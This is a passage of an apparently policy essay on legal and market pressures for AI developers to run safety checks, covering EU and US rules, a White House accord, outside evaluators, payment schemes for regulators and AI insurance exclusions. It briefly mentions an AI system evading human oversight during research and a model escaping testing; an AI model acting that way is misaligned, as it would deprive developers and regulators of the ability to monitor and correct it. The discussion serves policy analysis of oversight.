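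The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered about the hacking incidents to be insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information about the companies' security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. A regulator that can demand more than a company chose to publish is much more likely than customers to find a skipped check.

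It is uncertain how far the law applies inside a developer. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the office will not apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies.

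Even on the Commission's reading, the Act would apply to an internal model mainly after something had gone wrong. If a developer used automated research for years and no model escaped, it would have to answer questions about that research only when it prepared to release a model.

### Fines smaller than the cost of a check

American law on advanced AI comes mostly from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with over $500m in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn in property damage. Before releasing a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power), the developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

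The law also requires developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models in their frameworks, and to send California officials summaries of their assessments of those risks. The risks could include an AI system evading human oversight while doing research, but would not usually include an experiment that was merely wrong.

A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For example, if its framework promises that a second team will replicate every important safety test, skipping a replication breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework itself, so the penalty for broken promises can lead it to promise less, or more vaguely, as well as to be honest.

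California's maximum civil penalty is $1m per violation. In the invented example, a developer that saved $6m by skipping one check could pay the maximum and still gain $5m, unless the case also drove away customers or led to lawsuits. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more than its fines. They cover employees responsible for assessing safety incidents, who are among the people most likely to know about a skipped check. But if these employees report it only to officials, customers may never find out.

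New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendment, follows California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, both still less than the $6m saving.

Other proposals would change who checks the developer and who pays for harm. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and originally offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would create a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate the same year, proposed treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over defective ones in federal court.

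Giving certified developers legal protection could strengthen or weaken their reason to run checks that buyers cannot see. If certifiers examined the evidence thoroughly, only careful developers would get the protection. If they did not, a developer could use a superficial certificate to reduce the damages it expected to pay, which would leave it less reason to run those checks.

A White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a page in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The proposal had not become law when the database collected it in July. If Congress adopted it without adding equivalent federal duties, developers would face less outside scrutiny than they do now.

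### Audits without penalties

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

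The accord, unlike the product liability rules, applies while a company is still training a model. It also provides for bad news to reach directors, who may know less about shortcuts than the research teams do. If the auditors read computing records and repeat some of the tests, they could find checks that the company skipped.

However, the accord concerns how models behave, especially in relation to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could verify all of these controls without reading the code of an ordinary experiment. A company that skipped replications of its automated research would probably not be breaking the accord.

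Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. They have the expertise to do so, but each has a reason to prefer standards that its own practices already meet. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and presents a model suggesting that it would not slow the race.

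The accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law as the technology develops. A first step could be a report due by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a government task force announced on 4 October must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

The government already examines some models before release, under a voluntary system that the president ordered in June. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the rules were secret and that smaller AI companies objected. Secrecy may protect sensitive methods of testing for weapons or hacking, but it also prevents customers from knowing what a model had to pass, so a pass gives them little evidence of careful research.

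### Evaluators who need an invitation

Outside evaluators usually test models only because developers let them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. Several testers often share one connection with a usage limit, so they may reach the limit before they finish a thorough evaluation.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this is why evaluators get short deadlines and limited access. METR says it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access and computing credits. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can face pressure like that on a Gujarat auditor who might lose a client, because a developer could shut it out, which would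 hurt an evaluator whose reputation depends on testing the newest models.

The auditing reforms in Gujarat changed several conditions at once, and the accord requires none of them.

| Condition | Gujarat after the reform | White House Accord | Voluntary testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | Left to each company | The developer decides whom to admit |
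| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Not specified | Varies; some evaluators take no fee |
| Who repeats the evaluator's work | Independent technicians | Nobody specified | Usually nobody |
| Who can punish the company for bad results | The state regulator | Nobody under the accord | Nobody, unless a law applies |

Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators would address the problem of access more directly. Someone working inside the company for months could read experiment logs, talk to researchers and ask why a replication was never run. Bringing in several organisations would also allow one to contradict another. But evaluators with an employee's access can come to sympathise with the company, and Anthropic would still influence who came in. A central body that chose and paid the evaluators would reduce this problem at little extra cost.

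Evaluators also need to start work early. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that harm no longer depends mainly on public release, because a dangerous model can already cause damage during training or internal tests. Testing during training would also help evaluators check the research behind a model. An evaluator who arrives a week before release can find faults in the finished model but has little time to repeat the months of experiments that produced it.

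### Paying evaluators for problems they prevent

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying an evaluator for each violation it finds can fail. The paper models a market in which governments require AI companies to hire private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see its decision before choosing whether to develop AI safely.

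Suppose good methods for catching violations cost a regulator an extra $1m, and the government pays it a $5m bounty for each violation it catches. If the regulator invests, the companies behave safely because they fear detection, so it catches nothing, earns no bounty and loses the $1m. If it does not invest, the companies cut safety, but it still catches nothing and saves the $1m, so a regulator that understands this will not invest.

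Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed a violation they should have found. If the payment is $2m, a regulator with good methods keeps companies safe and earns $1m after costs. One with poor methods misses violations and earns nothing if the government notices.

The government must therefore be able to discover what the regulator missed. In Gujarat, independent technicians did this by measuring emissions again. For automated research, a government could plant faulty experiments among the records or ask a second team to repeat a random sample. Without a test of this kind, a careless evaluator would collect the same $2m as a careful one and save the cost of good methods.

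The model also assumes that companies can see how good their regulator is and will cut safety if it is bad. If they would behave safely anyway, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, because it has no unsafe behavior to miss. It may then be unprepared when a less scrupulous company arrives. The recommended payments are therefore most useful where companies respond strongly to the chance of being caught.

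### Objections about secrecy and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Records of automated research may reveal a training method worth far more than the audit fee, and an evaluator who later joined a rival could take that knowledge with them. Giving outsiders access also creates more accounts for hackers to attack.

The European product liability directive requires judges to consider a company's legitimate interest in confidentiality before ordering disclosure, and lets them take measures to keep the information secret during and after the case. An outside evaluator could work under similar limits, reading records on the AI developer's own computers and publishing only whether the required checks took place. This would protect most trade secrets, but customers would have to trust the evaluator's summary.

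Cost is a more serious objection when good tests require rare materials. An evaluator told Axios that a developer had asked for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious software weaknesses that are not yet public. To build it responsibly, the evaluator would have to compete with foreign governments to buy information about such weaknesses, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1m to $2m before anyone ran the test. One AI company replied that its model could search the open internet for new weaknesses, which would save money but could expose real systems to attack.

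A $2m inspection costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1bn a year and 20% for one that earns $10m. SB 53 limits the burden on small companies by reserving its main duties for large ones. That seems reasonable as long as small companies cannot build equally dangerous models, but falling costs could let them do so.

Not every check needs an expensive test. Confirming that a replication took place may require only access to computing records and a few interviews. Judging whether the replication was done well costs more, but an inspector can closely read just a random sample of results. A developer would have a weaker case for objecting to the cost of these checks than to the cost of a new cybersecurity benchmark.

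### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers could in principle do some of this inspection, since they lose money when a careless client causes harm. Some have instead moved to avoid the risk. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability policies.

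These exclusions could increase demand for checks. In the invented example, the check saves customers $12m in expected losses. Customers have little reason to help pay for it if their insurers cover AI failures. An exclusion leaves them to bear those losses, which gives them a strong reason to ask whether the developer ran the check, but this helps only if the developer can answer convincingly.

Some specialist insurers cover AI failures. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, arranges policies through Lloyd's of London that pay if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. Both companies link cover to evidence about quality, but they examine how a finished product behaves. A developer would therefore gain little from showing them that it had replicated the research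 behind the product.

AI developers' insurance appears small compared with the harm they might cause. Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI had up to $300m of insurance for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300m would cover less than a third of the $1,000m loss from the flaw in the invented example, and almost none of the loss from the disaster.

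The EU's product liability directive requires the European Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report is not due until December 2030.
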